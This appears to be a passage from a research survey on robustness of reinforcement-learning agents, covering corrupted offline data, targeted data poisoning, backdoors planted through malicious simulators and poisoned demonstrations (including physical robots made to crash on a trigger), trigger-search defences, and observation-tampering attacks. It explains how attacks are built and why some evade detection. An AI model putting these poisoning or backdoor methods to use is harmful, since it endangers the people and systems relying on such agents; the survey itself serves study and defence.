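| Adversarial corruption | 22.5 | 36.0 | 38.2 | 40.1 |

The paper describes the improvement as consistent, which is true for IQL, but RIQL got worse in 4 of 12 cases. On Hopper with adversarial mixed corruption, RIQL's score fell from 60.4 to 49.8. Each setting had only three runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The distance $\rho$ varied from 0.1 to 1 between tasks and would be hard to choose without a clean environment to test in. The tests left out false next states, so they don't show whether flatter solutions help with the corruption that hurts IQL most.

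### Agents that continue learning online

Some developers train an agent on a log and then let it improve through live experience. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, corrupted both stages, at rates of 30% for the log and 50% for the live experience. The corruption affected only what the agent stored and later learned from, so the agent always perceived its surroundings correctly.

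They found that corrupted logs produce policies that give small probabilities to many bad actions. This matters little in an offline test, where the agent always takes its most probable action. In live training, the agent samples from the whole policy and wastes time on the bad actions. An existing method, policy expansion (PEX), freezes the old policy, trains a new one beside it, and chooses between their proposed actions according to estimated value. He and colleagues' version, RPEX, adds a term that depends on

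$$\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}$$

An action that is 1 worse than average gets a value of −2 if the policy proposes it half the time, and −100 if it proposes it 1% of the time. Rare bad actions, which corruption is most likely to produce, therefore get the largest penalties. All the agents in the next table started from RIQL, and the scores are averages over the same three tasks.

| Corrupted part | Before live training | After: RIQL | After: RIQL with PEX | After: RPEX |
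|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 43.4 | 22.5 | 30.8 | 42.0 |
| Actions | 68.4 | 64.8 | 90.9 | 103.1 |
| Rewards | 66.1 | 69.8 | 83.0 | 91.6 |
| Next states | 55.5 | 62.3 | 61.7 | 63.9 |

RPEX had the best average score for every type of corruption, but with false states, its agent was still slightly worse after live training than before. RIQL by itself lost almost half its score. In Walker2d with false next states, doubling the size of the live noise from the main settings lowered scores, even though the noise affected 30% of the experience instead of 50%. RPEX fell from 92.2 to 77.8, and RIQL with PEX fell from 89.5 to 37.6.

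### Attackers who choose which records to change

In all of these benchmarks, the attacker picks records at random. Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed how much more damage an attacker can do by choosing them. Their attack looks at the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between a record's target and the current Q-value. Records with large errors affect training most. If $\delta_i$ is the error of record $i$ and $\epsilon_i$ the size of the change to it, the attacker solves

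$$\max \sum_i |\delta_i|\,\epsilon_i \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_i \epsilon_i^2 \le C$$

The best solution makes each change proportional to the error. With two records whose errors are 1 and 7 and a budget of 50, changes of 1 and 7 give a total of 50, while two equal changes of 5 give 40.

The experiments tested attacks on four algorithms on Walker2d. CQL lowers the estimated value of actions that aren't in the log, while BCQ and BEAR keep the agent close to the logged actions. The table shows returns at the setting with the greatest effect.

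| | Clean data | Random noise | Directed changes, random records | Equal changes, records with large errors | Changes proportional to error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3,718 | 3,152 | 2,129 | 929 | 681 |
| BCQ | 2,984 | 2,751 | 1,653 | 652 | 522 |
| BEAR | 2,763 | 2,526 | 1,524 | 565 | 411 |
| IQL | 1,779 | 1,746 | 1,587 | 1,291 | 1,197 |

Random noise reduced CQL's return by 15%, and the strongest attack reduced it by 82%. Most of the difference came from choosing which records to alter and the direction of each change. Dividing the budget in proportion to the error added less, and in one of the 28 comparisons it did slightly worse than making equal changes. IQL was again the most robust, although it had the lowest return on clean data. Qiu and colleagues did not test RIQL, and they report no results to support the abstract's claim that the attack evades detection.

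In *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025) chose which records to corrupt by their rarity. Their attacker trains an agent on the log and uses its encoder to group similar pairs of state and action. The attacker then reduces each stretch of the log to a short pattern of groups, removing repeats so that a long straight drive doesn't hide a rare turn. Finally, the attacker alters the rarest patterns until they look like common ones, so an agent later trained on the altered log has no examples of those behaviours.

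Their analysis explains why sequences are vulnerable. If a good policy takes some action up to $\kappa$ times as often as it appears in the log, it may produce a sequence of $l$ such actions up to $\kappa^l$ times as often, which is 32 times for $\kappa=2$ and $l=5$. Changing 1% of the data by 5% reduced performance by as much as 90%. An attacker with access to 1% of the data achieved 86% of the effect of full access.

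### Theory and tests compared

The theorems on offline learning assume an attacker who can read the whole log, choose which records to change and replace them with anything. The standard benchmarks test a much weaker attacker. Reversing the sign of 30% of the rewards at random multiplies the average reward by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which leaves the ranking of the policies unchanged. This may explain why EDAC scored higher with "adversarial" rewards than with random ones. Even optimised changes can be mild. In He and colleagues' adversarial test, the attacker takes only two small gradient steps.

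Defenses for live training have also been tested against weak attacks. Xu and colleagues report that Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested a policy-gradient algorithm with a robustness guarantee by reversing the signs of rewards. When Xu and colleagues let this attack corrupt 1% of steps, a TD3 agent on Hopper still scored 3,157, compared with 159 under action evasion. They warn that weak tests can give "a false sense of security". Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used an attacker that knew all the parameters, and their tests came closer to the theory.

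The benchmarks also cover only one way of corrupting a log. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes edits to finished records from interference during data collection. An edit affects one record, but interference can change everything that follows in the same episode.

In another respect, the tests are harsher than the theory can handle. Yang and colleagues proved that corruption costs an idealised form of IQL at most

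$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}}$$

plus ordinary imitation errors. Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $M$ measures coverage and is at least 1, $N$ is the number of records, and $\zeta$ is the total corruption. Suppose that rewards are at most 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and an attacker changes 30% of them by 1. The bound is then at least 15,000, although no policy can earn more than 100. It drops below 100 only if the attacker changes fewer than about one record in 80,000. The proof also assumes that IQL has already found the correct value function, and the separate result for the Huber loss assumes noise that averages zero, which an attacker has no reason to respect.

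RIQL's guarantee therefore explains little of its success in the benchmarks. Pessimism has strong theoretical support, but EDAC, which relies on it, did far worse than IQL. None of these comparisons include the theoretical learners for linear tasks, and Tran and colleagues published their guarantee for sparse data without experiments.

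## Simulator and robot experiments on backdoors in agents

The attacks in the previous section lower an agent's return all the time. An agent with a backdoor earns a normal return until a trigger appears, then takes an action that the attacker chose in advance. For example, a delivery robot with a backdoor might cross roads safely for months, then drive in front of a car when it sees a certain sticker on a lamp post.

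Experiments on such agents usually report two measures. The first is the attack success rate, the share of triggered states in which the agent takes the target action. An exact match is practically impossible when actions are continuous, such as wheel speeds, so *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts a success if every number in the action is within 0.2 of the target, on a scale from −1 to 1. The second is the agent's return without the trigger, which should be close to a clean agent's if the backdoor is well hidden.

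### From false rewards to a false simulator

TrojDRL (2019) adds a trigger to some of the observations during training and raises the reward when the agent responds with the target action. A stronger version also overrides some of the agent's actions. SleeperNets (2024) edits the stored record after an episode has finished, so it can base the false rewards on what happened later in the episode. Q-Incept (2025) uses the rewards to learn which actions led to high returns, and alters stored actions as well as rewards.

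Later attacks did not always require less access than earlier ones. Rathbun and colleagues point out that editing finished episodes often requires malware with access to the training computer's memory, which is more intrusive than TrojDRL's step-by-step changes. All three attacks also require changing the rewards. Popular robot simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet only receive actions and return states, and the user's own code computes the rewards, so someone who published a malicious simulator of this kind could not use any of the three attacks.

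Daze, which Rathbun and colleagues released in February 2026, neither reads nor changes rewards, and the attacker doesn't need to know the task or the learning algorithm. The attacker does need control of the simulator throughout training, including which of the agent's actions it carries out. Rathbun and colleagues call Daze the first backdoor attack on agents that doesn't use rewards. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) had already demonstrated a supply-chain attack that plants backdoors through an agent's ordinary interactions with supplied parts of its environment.

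### Why the agent learns to obey

During training, the simulator occasionally adds the trigger to what the agent observes. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator removes the trigger and lets the agent continue from the same situation. Otherwise, the simulator replaces the agent's actions with random ones for a while.

Suppose ordinary play from some state is worth 10 and a spell of random play lowers this to 4. Obeying the trigger is then worth 10 and ignoring it 4, so the agent gains 6 by obeying. Every reward is correct for what happened in the simulator, so a check of the reward code would find nothing wrong.

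The simulator never carries out the target action when the agent chooses it, whereas a real robot would. An agent trained in the simulator can therefore learn to accelerate at the trigger without ever experiencing the resulting crash.

The proof that this works requires random play to be bad. Rathbun and colleagues call a policy $\pi$ reasonable if, in every state $s$,

$$V_\pi(s) > \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\,\mathcal{U}}\left[Q_\pi(s,a')\right]$$

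where $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ and $\mathcal{U}$ picks every action with equal probability. The policy must do better than one random action followed by its usual behaviour. The assumption is that for every policy that isn't reasonable, some reasonable policy has a higher expected return in every state. They then proved that any policy that is optimal in the corrupted simulator always takes the target action when it observes the trigger, and is also optimal for the original task when there is no trigger.

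Strictly, the assumption fails if there is even one state in which all actions are equally good, such as a moment in a video game when nothing the player does matters. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the result should usually still hold, because a series of random moves will probably carry the agent into states where bad choices lower its reward. The theorem also assumes that triggered observations never occur naturally. It describes optimal policies, which real training only approximates, so experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect.

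### Results in simulation

The main tests used PPO agents with continuous actions, and the trigger appeared in 1% of training steps. In Reacher, a robot arm has to touch a target. In one of the last two tasks, a robot has to cross a junction after another robot has passed. In the other, a robot has to carry a ball on a plate to a table.

| Simulated task | Attack success: Daze | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Return without trigger: Daze | Clean agent |
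|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Crossing | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% | 227 | 238 |
| Carrying a ball | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% | 393 | 441 |

Daze was the only attack with a high success rate in every task. SleeperNets did better at the crossing, but its agents' average return without the trigger fell to 159, which might alert their owner. The older attacks were designed for agents that choose from a short list of actions, so Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them. Three of the four researchers had also created SleeperNets and Q-Incept, so they had the expertise to adapt SleeperNets well, but another adaptation might do better.

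Daze also disturbed more of the training than the 1% figure covers. In HalfCheetah, the agent made random moves in another 2% of the steps. The researchers report that showing the trigger more often did not improve the older attacks.

On four Atari video games, where the agent chooses from a list of actions, the differences between the attacks nearly disappeared. Daze succeeded in 97.6% to 99.9% of cases with the trigger in 0.3% of steps. SleeperNets succeeded every time, Q-Incept in at least 99.2% of cases, and TrojDRL in 88.2% to 98.6%. Daze's advantage in these games is that it achieves about the same result without access to the rewards.

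Daze worked even better on TD3 agents, with success rates of at least 99.5% in the first three tasks of the table. It was less reliable against DQN. On the game Breakout, it succeeded 74.1% of the time with the trigger in 0.3% of steps and 90.1% with the trigger in 1%. On Hopper, the length of the random spell mattered more than how often the trigger appeared.

In HalfCheetah, Hopper and Reacher, the trigger was an extra number added to the agent's observation, which a real sensor would never produce. The crossing and ball tasks used a plus-shaped object that the robot's simulated depth camera could detect, so they are better evidence of what an attacker could do outside a simulator.

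### Tests on real robots

Rathbun and colleagues transferred the policies for the crossing and ball tasks to physical robots, a TurtleBot2 and a Fetch. They cut a plus shape out of foam and hung it from the ceiling as the trigger. The TurtleBot normally waited for the other robot to pass before crossing, but when the trigger was present it began to stop, then drove on and hit the other robot. The Fetch delivered the ball when there was no trigger. When it saw the trigger, it spun left, crashed into a wall and dropped the ball.

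The hardware tests show that a simulated backdoor can work on a physical robot, but they don't measure how often. The evidence is videos and speed measurements from two runs for each task, and the paper gives no success rate or total number of trials for the physical robots. It lists the crossing and ball tasks under "Real World Environments" in its main results, but their success rates of 92.3% and 93.2% come from the simulator. Even if both runs of a task had included the trigger and both attacks had succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 22%, since an attack with that rate would succeed twice in a row about 5% of the time.

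The physical rooms were also close copies of the simulated ones, with flat walls to hide the background. A busy street would be a much harder test for both the trigger and the robot's ordinary policy.

*Diffusion-Guided Backdoor Attacks in Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured attack success on a physical robot, a TurtleBot3 that had to drive to a goal around obstacles using a camera and a laser scanner. The trigger was a small printed patch on the floor, which could affect the camera images but not the laser readings. The robot's standard safety software, which limits speed, smooths movements and avoids collisions, stayed on in every test. An attack counted as successful if the robot turned, drove straight on or stopped as the attacker wanted.

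| Attack, with 5% of the training steps poisoned | Reached the goal without trigger (PPO) | Attack success (PPO) | Attack success (TRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 11.9% |
| New attack | 89.1% | 83.5% | 76.3% |

TRPO is an older algorithm related to PPO, and BadRL is a 2024 attack that poisons only the most influential training states. The new attack selects what to poison in a similar way, but also trains the agent on many variations of the patch, made by an image generator, instead of one fixed design. Its success rate on PPO fell from 83.5% to 43.4% with a single fixed patch, and to 51.6% when the poisoned steps were chosen at random.

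Huang and colleagues blame the weak results of the older attacks on the safety software, which suppresses abrupt commands. They never switched the software off, so their experiments don't isolate this cause. The drop with a fixed patch under the same safety software suggests that changes in lighting and viewing angle mattered at least as much. The comparison with older attacks is also uneven, because the new method requires control of the training. The paper describes an attacker who can only poison training data, but the method retrains the policy with an extra objective that rewards obedience to the patch.

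How well backdoors carry over from simulators to robots remains largely unmeasured. Rathbun and colleagues give success rates only for the simulator, while Huang and colleagues give them only for the robots and don't state the number of trials. SleeperNets scored 21.3% on the TurtleBot3 after a perfect score on Atari games, but the drop may have little to do with hardware, because SleeperNets also did badly in three of the five simulated tasks with continuous actions.

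Rathbun and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, their backdoor is the first to cause harmful behaviour in a real robot. The TurtleBot3 paper dates from a few weeks earlier, in January 2026, so it is unclear which group was first.

### Triggers in recorded data and demonstrations

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without touching a simulator, by altering the logs that an offline agent learns from. BAFFLE (2022) did this by adding a trigger to randomly chosen records, replacing the recorded actions with bad ones and attaching high rewards. *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instead picks records with large temporal-difference errors, as does the untriggered attack by two of the same researchers described in the previous section.

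The trigger sets one of the robot's sensor readings to a value that is normal alone but unlikely given the other readings. The bad action stays close to the actions in the log. Both choices help the attack work against cautious algorithms such as CQL, which penalize anything unlike the log. The table shows the return of a CQL agent on Walker2d.

| When the trigger appears | BAFFLE, 10% of records poisoned | CS-GBA, 5% of records poisoned |
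|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,402 | 3,430 |
| Every 50 steps | 3,345 | 3,176 |
| Every 20 steps | 3,234 | 3,166 |
| Every 10 steps | 1,336 | 452 |
| 20 steps in a row | 2,175 | 1,791 |

The damage depends heavily on how often the trigger appears. A trigger every ten steps reduced the agent's return by 87%, but one every 20 steps reduced it by only 8%, perhaps because the simulated robot had time to regain its balance. A single burst of five consecutive triggered steps, starting at a random moment, reduced the return by 42%, to 1,973.

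Zhao and colleagues report returns but not how often the agent took the intended action, so some of the loss could come from the false sensor reading itself. One of their comparisons suggests that the false reading caused only a small part of the loss on Walker2d. When they poisoned randomly chosen records instead, the same trigger every ten steps lowered the return only from 3,485 to 2,972. Raising the poisoned share to 10% would make the attack easier to notice, because the return without the trigger fell from 3,430 to 2,382, and by half on Hopper.

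In behavioural cloning, a network learns without rewards, by copying an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, added a small red square to some of the frames in which a simulated racing driver accelerated. They left the actions unchanged, so every demonstration was still correct. The network learned to associate the square with accelerating, just as the encoders trained on pictures of dogs and triggers learned to associate the dogs with the triggers.

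With 5% of the accelerating frames marked, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, the trained driver accelerated in 96% of frames with the square, compared with 31% for a driver trained on clean data. Its average score without the trigger was 839, compared with 841 for the clean driver. A patch of random noise, which is harder to notice, worked 80% of the time.

Almost complete control over single actions did not by itself cause much harm. Kalra and colleagues let an attacker show the red square 100 times per race. Showing it at random moments lowered the average score only from 833 to 795, because accelerating on a straight road does no damage. The attacker then showed it only when the network was very sure that it should do something other than accelerate, such as turn in a sharp bend. The average score fell to −4,732, although it varied enormously between races. The attack success rate would be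 the same in both cases, so it is a poor measure of danger unless an experiment also reports what happened after the trigger.

### Methods that keep networks able to learn

Networks trained by reward tend to become less able to learn as training goes on, and developers use various methods to prevent this. In *Angel or Demon* (May 2026), Ma, Lin and colleagues tested whether these methods change how easily an agent acquires a backdoor. The study covers 14,664 cases in nine simulated control tasks, using four attacks, including TrojDRL and SleeperNets. The attacker poisoned the agent from the start of training in half of the cases, and in the rest retrained a finished agent with a backdoor and republished it.

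The methods had little effect on the attack success rate when the poisoning began at the start of training. They had more effect on retrained agents, where six of the seven tended to weaken the backdoor. Clipping large weights worked best, lowering the success rate by an average of 17%. But it also lowered performance on the ordinary task by 20%, which would make it hard to recommend as a defence.

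The exception was sharpness-aware minimisation, which Xu and Chen used to protect offline agents against corrupted logs but which can also make backdoors more persistent. In the robot tasks, it raised the average attack success rate on retrained agents from 18% to 33% and also improved their ordinary performance. Combining it with some of the other methods raised the success rate further, to as much as 42%. Ma and colleagues explain that the technique makes what the network learns, including the backdoor, less sensitive to small changes in its weights.

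They also found that poisoning made the sharpness of the loss fluctuate over a range about seven times as wide as in clean training, which could serve as a warning sign. Sharpness in clean training differs a lot between tasks, though, so a single alarm threshold wouldn't work. Sharpness-aware minimisation also removes nearly all of the extra fluctuation, so the agents most open to retraining attacks would be the hardest to detect this way. A developer who downloads a finished agent can't monitor its training, so they couldn't use this sign.

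### Searching for the trigger

A developer in that position can still test the agent's behaviour. In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) treat the search for a backdoor as a planning problem. Their defence needs a simulator but no access to the agent's weights or training data. They built it mainly for triggers that consist of a sequence of moves by an opponent, such as a few odd steps by a rival robot. Checking one observation at a time would miss such a trigger.

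The defence chooses the opponent's moves using Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method well known from board-game programs. It tries short sequences of moves, records how badly the agent does after each, and spends most of its effort extending and varying the most damaging ones. A sequence counts as a trigger if it reliably makes the agent fail when replayed.

The table shows how often each method found at least one trigger within 1,000 episodes. PolicyCleanse is an earlier defence that trains a second agent to provoke the suspect agent. Ant and Humanoid are races between two simulated robots. In the mobile network, the suspect agent assigns phones to base stations, and the three versions differ in how readily the backdoor responds to its trigger.

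| Share of searches that found a trigger | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Mobile network, very responsive backdoor | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Mobile network, moderately responsive | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Mobile network, rarely responsive | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The search raised no false alarms on clean agents in these tests. Its main weakness was with backdoors that seldom responded, which it missed more than a quarter of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a search of this kind can never rule out a backdoor. Repeating the search from different starting points helps but requires more simulation.

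Once a trigger is known, the defence can protect the agent without retraining it. If the opponent makes a move close to a known trigger, the defence simulates several possible responses and replaces the agent's action with the most promising one. In Humanoid, this raised the agent's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 39.7% for PolicyCleanse. A clean agent won only 47.0%, so part of the gain must come from planning ahead, which would help even an agent without a backdoor. In Ant, PolicyCleanse did better, with a win rate of 40.3% compared with 31.3% for this defence. Replacing each action took about 2,000 simulated steps in these two tasks, which could be too slow for a fast-moving robot.

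Plan2Cleanse also works against image patches like TrojDRL's. In the game Pong, the trigger lowered the agent's score from 1.00 to 0.03, and the defence restored it to 0.95. Two older defences, BIRD and Provable Defense, did about as well, but both need clean data. Rathbun and colleagues cite their own earlier work showing that attackers can design triggers that evade both older defences. Chen and colleagues' main experiments do not include an attacker who prepared for Plan2Cleanse.

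No published test shows a defence working against Daze. Clean data is hard to obtain when the simulator itself is malicious, and the random moves look much like domain randomisation, the noise that developers add to simulators so that policies cope better with the real world. Plan2Cleanse looks for triggers that lower the agent's return, but in the corrupted simulator, obeying the trigger does not lower it. The defender would need an independent simulator, and would also have to guess what kind of object the trigger might be, since the search can only try inputs that it can generate. For now, Rathbun and colleagues recommend using open-source or in-house simulators whose code the user can inspect, although they warn that an inspection may miss a well-hidden attack.

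## Experiments that tamper with what a trained agent observes

In these experiments, the attacker changes only what the agent observes after training. The training is clean and the policy is sound, so inspecting the training data, rewards or simulator would reveal nothing wrong. Backdoor attacks, by contrast, alter some of the agent's observations during training.

### Acting on a false observation

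At step $t$, the true state is $s_t$ and the agent should receive the observation $o_t$. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta_t$:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot\mid o_t+\delta_t), \qquad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t), \qquad \|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The last condition means that no number in the observation changes by more than $\epsilon$. The agent chooses its action from the false observation, but the environment's next state depends on that action and the true current state.

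When a classifier misreads a photograph, it makes one mistake, but an agent's mistake may also reduce its later rewards. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for each correct step along a pavement in a 100-step episode, and tampering makes it step the wrong way 1% of the time. If it recovers at once, its average total reward is 99. If a wrong step leaves it in a ditch for the rest of the episode, the average is $0.99 + 0.99^2 + \cdots + 0.99^{100}$, or about 63, so the same error rate loses it about 37 times as much reward.

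The harm also depends on where the agent is. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a narrow bridge, where a badly distorted view can make crossing practically impossible. On open ground, an agent can recover from the same distortion.

### From Atari games to a formal model

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) made the first such attacks on trained agents. They used the fast gradient sign method, which calculates how each pixel affects the policy's loss and shifts every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases it. They tested agents trained with three algorithms on four Atari games. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 often cut the return by half or more. Perturbations computed on one agent also harmed others trained for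 the same game, though less when the learning algorithm differed.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard formulation of this problem, the state-adversarial MDP. It adds to an ordinary MDP a set $B(s)$ of false states that the attacker may show the agent when the true state is $s$. For a fixed policy, finding the most harmful false states to show is itself a solvable planning problem. A follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), trains a second agent to choose them.

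Finding the best policy is harder because there may not be one. Suppose the correct action is "left" in room A and "right" in room B, and the attacker can make either room look like the other. Always going left is best in room A but useless in room B, and the reverse is true of always going right. Choosing by coin toss is correct half the time in both rooms, which no deterministic policy can match. Zhang and colleagues used a three-state example to prove that random policies can beat every deterministic one and that sometimes no policy is best in every state.

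They also bounded the damage. If $D$ is the largest change in action probabilities that the attacker can cause, measured by total variation distance, then the loss in expected return is at most

$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, D$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. Take rewards between 0 and 1 and a $D$ of 0.01. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss is at most 1.8 out of a possible 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 198, although no policy can earn more than 100, so it guarantees nothing. It still suggests a defence, which is to train the policy to act alike on similar observations.

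### Opponents who only make legal moves

An attacker rarely has direct access to a victim's pixels. Gleave (2020) points out in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* that other drivers can influence what a self-driving car's camera captures, but can't add noise to arbitrary pixels or make a building disappear. He and his collaborators therefore attacked the victim through the behaviour of an opponent in the same environment.

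The victims were simulated humanoid robots that had learned penalty shootouts, blocking and sumo wrestling by playing against copies of themselves. The researchers trained an opponent against each fixed victim, using less than 3% as many steps as the victim's training had taken. In the shootout and blocking games, the opponent lay on the ground in odd positions, never standing up or touching the victim, and the victim usually lost.

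To find out why the adversarial opponents won, the researchers fixed the victims' reading of the opponent's position at a typical value. These blinded victims did worse against normal opponents but much better against the adversarial ones, so the harm came from what the victims saw. Retraining a victim against the adversary in half of its episodes made it robust to that adversary but slightly weaker against normal opponents. When the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained victim, they found a new adversary that won by tripping it.

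### Changing what a picture means

Most attacks on image-based agents since 2017 have kept each pixel close to its true value. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that several defences look strong only because such attacks barely change a picture's content. Their attack, SHIFT, sets no limit on how much each pixel can change. It can remove a pedestrian from a crossing while leaving the rest of the street intact.

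SHIFT uses a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise in many small steps. The attacker first trains the model on ordinary episodes to produce a plausible next frame from the last four frames and actions. During the attack, each denoising step also shifts the frame towards one that would make the victim choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state. An autoencoder trained on clean frames then makes the frame more realistic.

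The SHIFT-O version continues from the true history, while SHIFT-I continues from the false frames already shown, so it can build a consistent story in which the car has already passed the crossing. The table gives average returns with tampering at every step. SA-DQN is a DQN agent with Zhang and colleagues' smoothness penalty. DP-DQN and DMBP use diffusion models to clean up observations. AirSim is a driving simulator.

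| Agent and attack | Pong | Freeway | Doom | AirSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no attack | 21.0 | 34.1 | 75.4 | 40.3 |
| DQN, SHIFT-O / SHIFT-I | −21.0 / −21.0 | 1.2 / 12.2 | −354 / −318 | 9.8 / 6.2 |
| SA-DQN, SHIFT-O / SHIFT-I | −21.0 / −20.8 | 19.4 / 19.4 | −375 / −337 | 5.4 / 3.7 |
| DP-DQN, SHIFT-O / SHIFT-I | −20.6 / −21.0 | 21.8 / 10.6 | −116 / −303 | 18.8 / 4.8 |
| DMBP, SHIFT-O / SHIFT-I | −14.0 / −20.6 | 22.0 / 19.2 | −185 / −302 | 20.8 / 6.2 |

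Pixel-limited attacks did far less damage. Against DP-DQN on Freeway, the agent still earned a return of about 29 under three of these attacks, which could change each pixel by up to 15 of 255 levels. They changed the agent's action in 3% to 10% of steps, compared with 23% for SHIFT-O and 51% for SHIFT-I.

SHIFT did less damage when Sun and colleagues limited it to attacking a quarter of the steps. In Doom, four of the five defended agents then kept a return above 60 against SHIFT-O. SHIFT-I remained strong at that rate, but it keeps showing the victim generated frames between attacks so that they stay consistent with earlier ones, and a single true frame would expose it. SHIFT-O's weakness is that objects vanish abruptly. Both versions need access to the victim's policy, its Q-function and the true state at every step.

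### Attacks learned from demonstrations

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, assumed an attacker with much less knowledge. The attacker had 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a matching simulator, but never saw the victim's network or tried inputs on it beforehand. The victims had learned to earn reward while staying within safety limits, such as a maximum speed.

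From these the attacker trains three models. A safety score separates the states in the recordings from those that a learner of the attacker's own reaches. That learner becomes the surrogate policy $\hat\pi$, and a dynamics model $f$ predicts the next observation. At each step, the attacker looks for the perturbation that makes the predicted next observation look least safe:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \hat c\big(f(o_t,\ \hat\pi(o_t+\delta))\big)$$

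Here $\hat c$ is the safety score, which is higher for states unlike those in the recordings. The attacker takes 25 small gradient steps and sends the result to the real controller. The table shows safety violations per episode at the largest budget reported for each task. Episodes last up to 300 steps in the first four tasks and 1,001 in MetaDrive, a driving simulator.

| Task | Largest change to any number ($\epsilon$) | Violations, no attack | Violations, attack |
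|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.20 | 1.14 | 124.80 |
| CarRun | 0.20 | 0.10 | 256.62 |
| DroneRun | 0.20 | 0.00 | 256.14 |
| DroneCircle | 0.05 | 0.16 | 54.82 |
| MetaDrive | 0.007 | 0.01 | 11.93 |

The MetaDrive agent's return fell only slightly, from 256.5 to 246.7, so an operator who watched only the reward would have missed the problem. Recordings of a different controller for the same task worked about as well as the victim's own. Keeping a controller's recordings secret would therefore give little protection if similar ones are public.

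The attack beat random noise of the same size in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget, and the three exceptions were at smaller budgets. On DroneRun with $\epsilon = 0.10$, random noise caused 128.8 violations and the attack caused 65.6, so part of the danger there comes from the controller's very low tolerance for error of any kind.

Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. An autoencoder turned each camera image into 128 numbers, and the policy used these and two speed readings to steer. The attacker altered the encoded numbers, not the camera image. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs, after a median of 93 steps. It stayed on the track in all 20 runs without an attack and all 5 with random noise.

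### What defences cost in clean return

One defence is adversarial training, in which the agent practises on attacked observations. Another is the smoothness penalty of Zhang and colleagues, which adds to the training loss

$$\kappa\ \max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid \hat s)\big)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the action probabilities differ and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. Fan and colleagues tested three versions of each defence at $\epsilon = 0.10$.

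| Violations per episode under attack | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Adversarial or noise training | 65.1–71.9 | 29.1–46.7 | 108.2–259.2 |
| Smoothness penalty | 0.8–56.1 | 9.9–15.3 | 0.0–28.6 |

The smoothness penalty worked better, but on DroneRun it lowered return without an attack from 1,137 to 553, and one of the three versions could barely do the task. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that their penalty improved clean performance in several environments. A cautious controller can also be robust without either defence. On CarRun, controllers that another algorithm had trained to drive more slowly gave up 7% to 15% of their clean return and had no violations at $\epsilon \le 0.10$.

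Adversarial training looks much better in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026). Four simulated robots share one policy and must reach their goals on an 8 × 8 grid, where a wrong turn by one can block the others. Ahmed combined attacked inputs with smoothness penalties, then added a "margin" term that rewards the policy for keeping the same action under random noise.

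| Training | Success without attack | Success in the worst of 21 attack settings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 95.8% | 2.5% |
| Attacked inputs and smoothness | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| The same, with the margin term | 95.0% | 77.5% |

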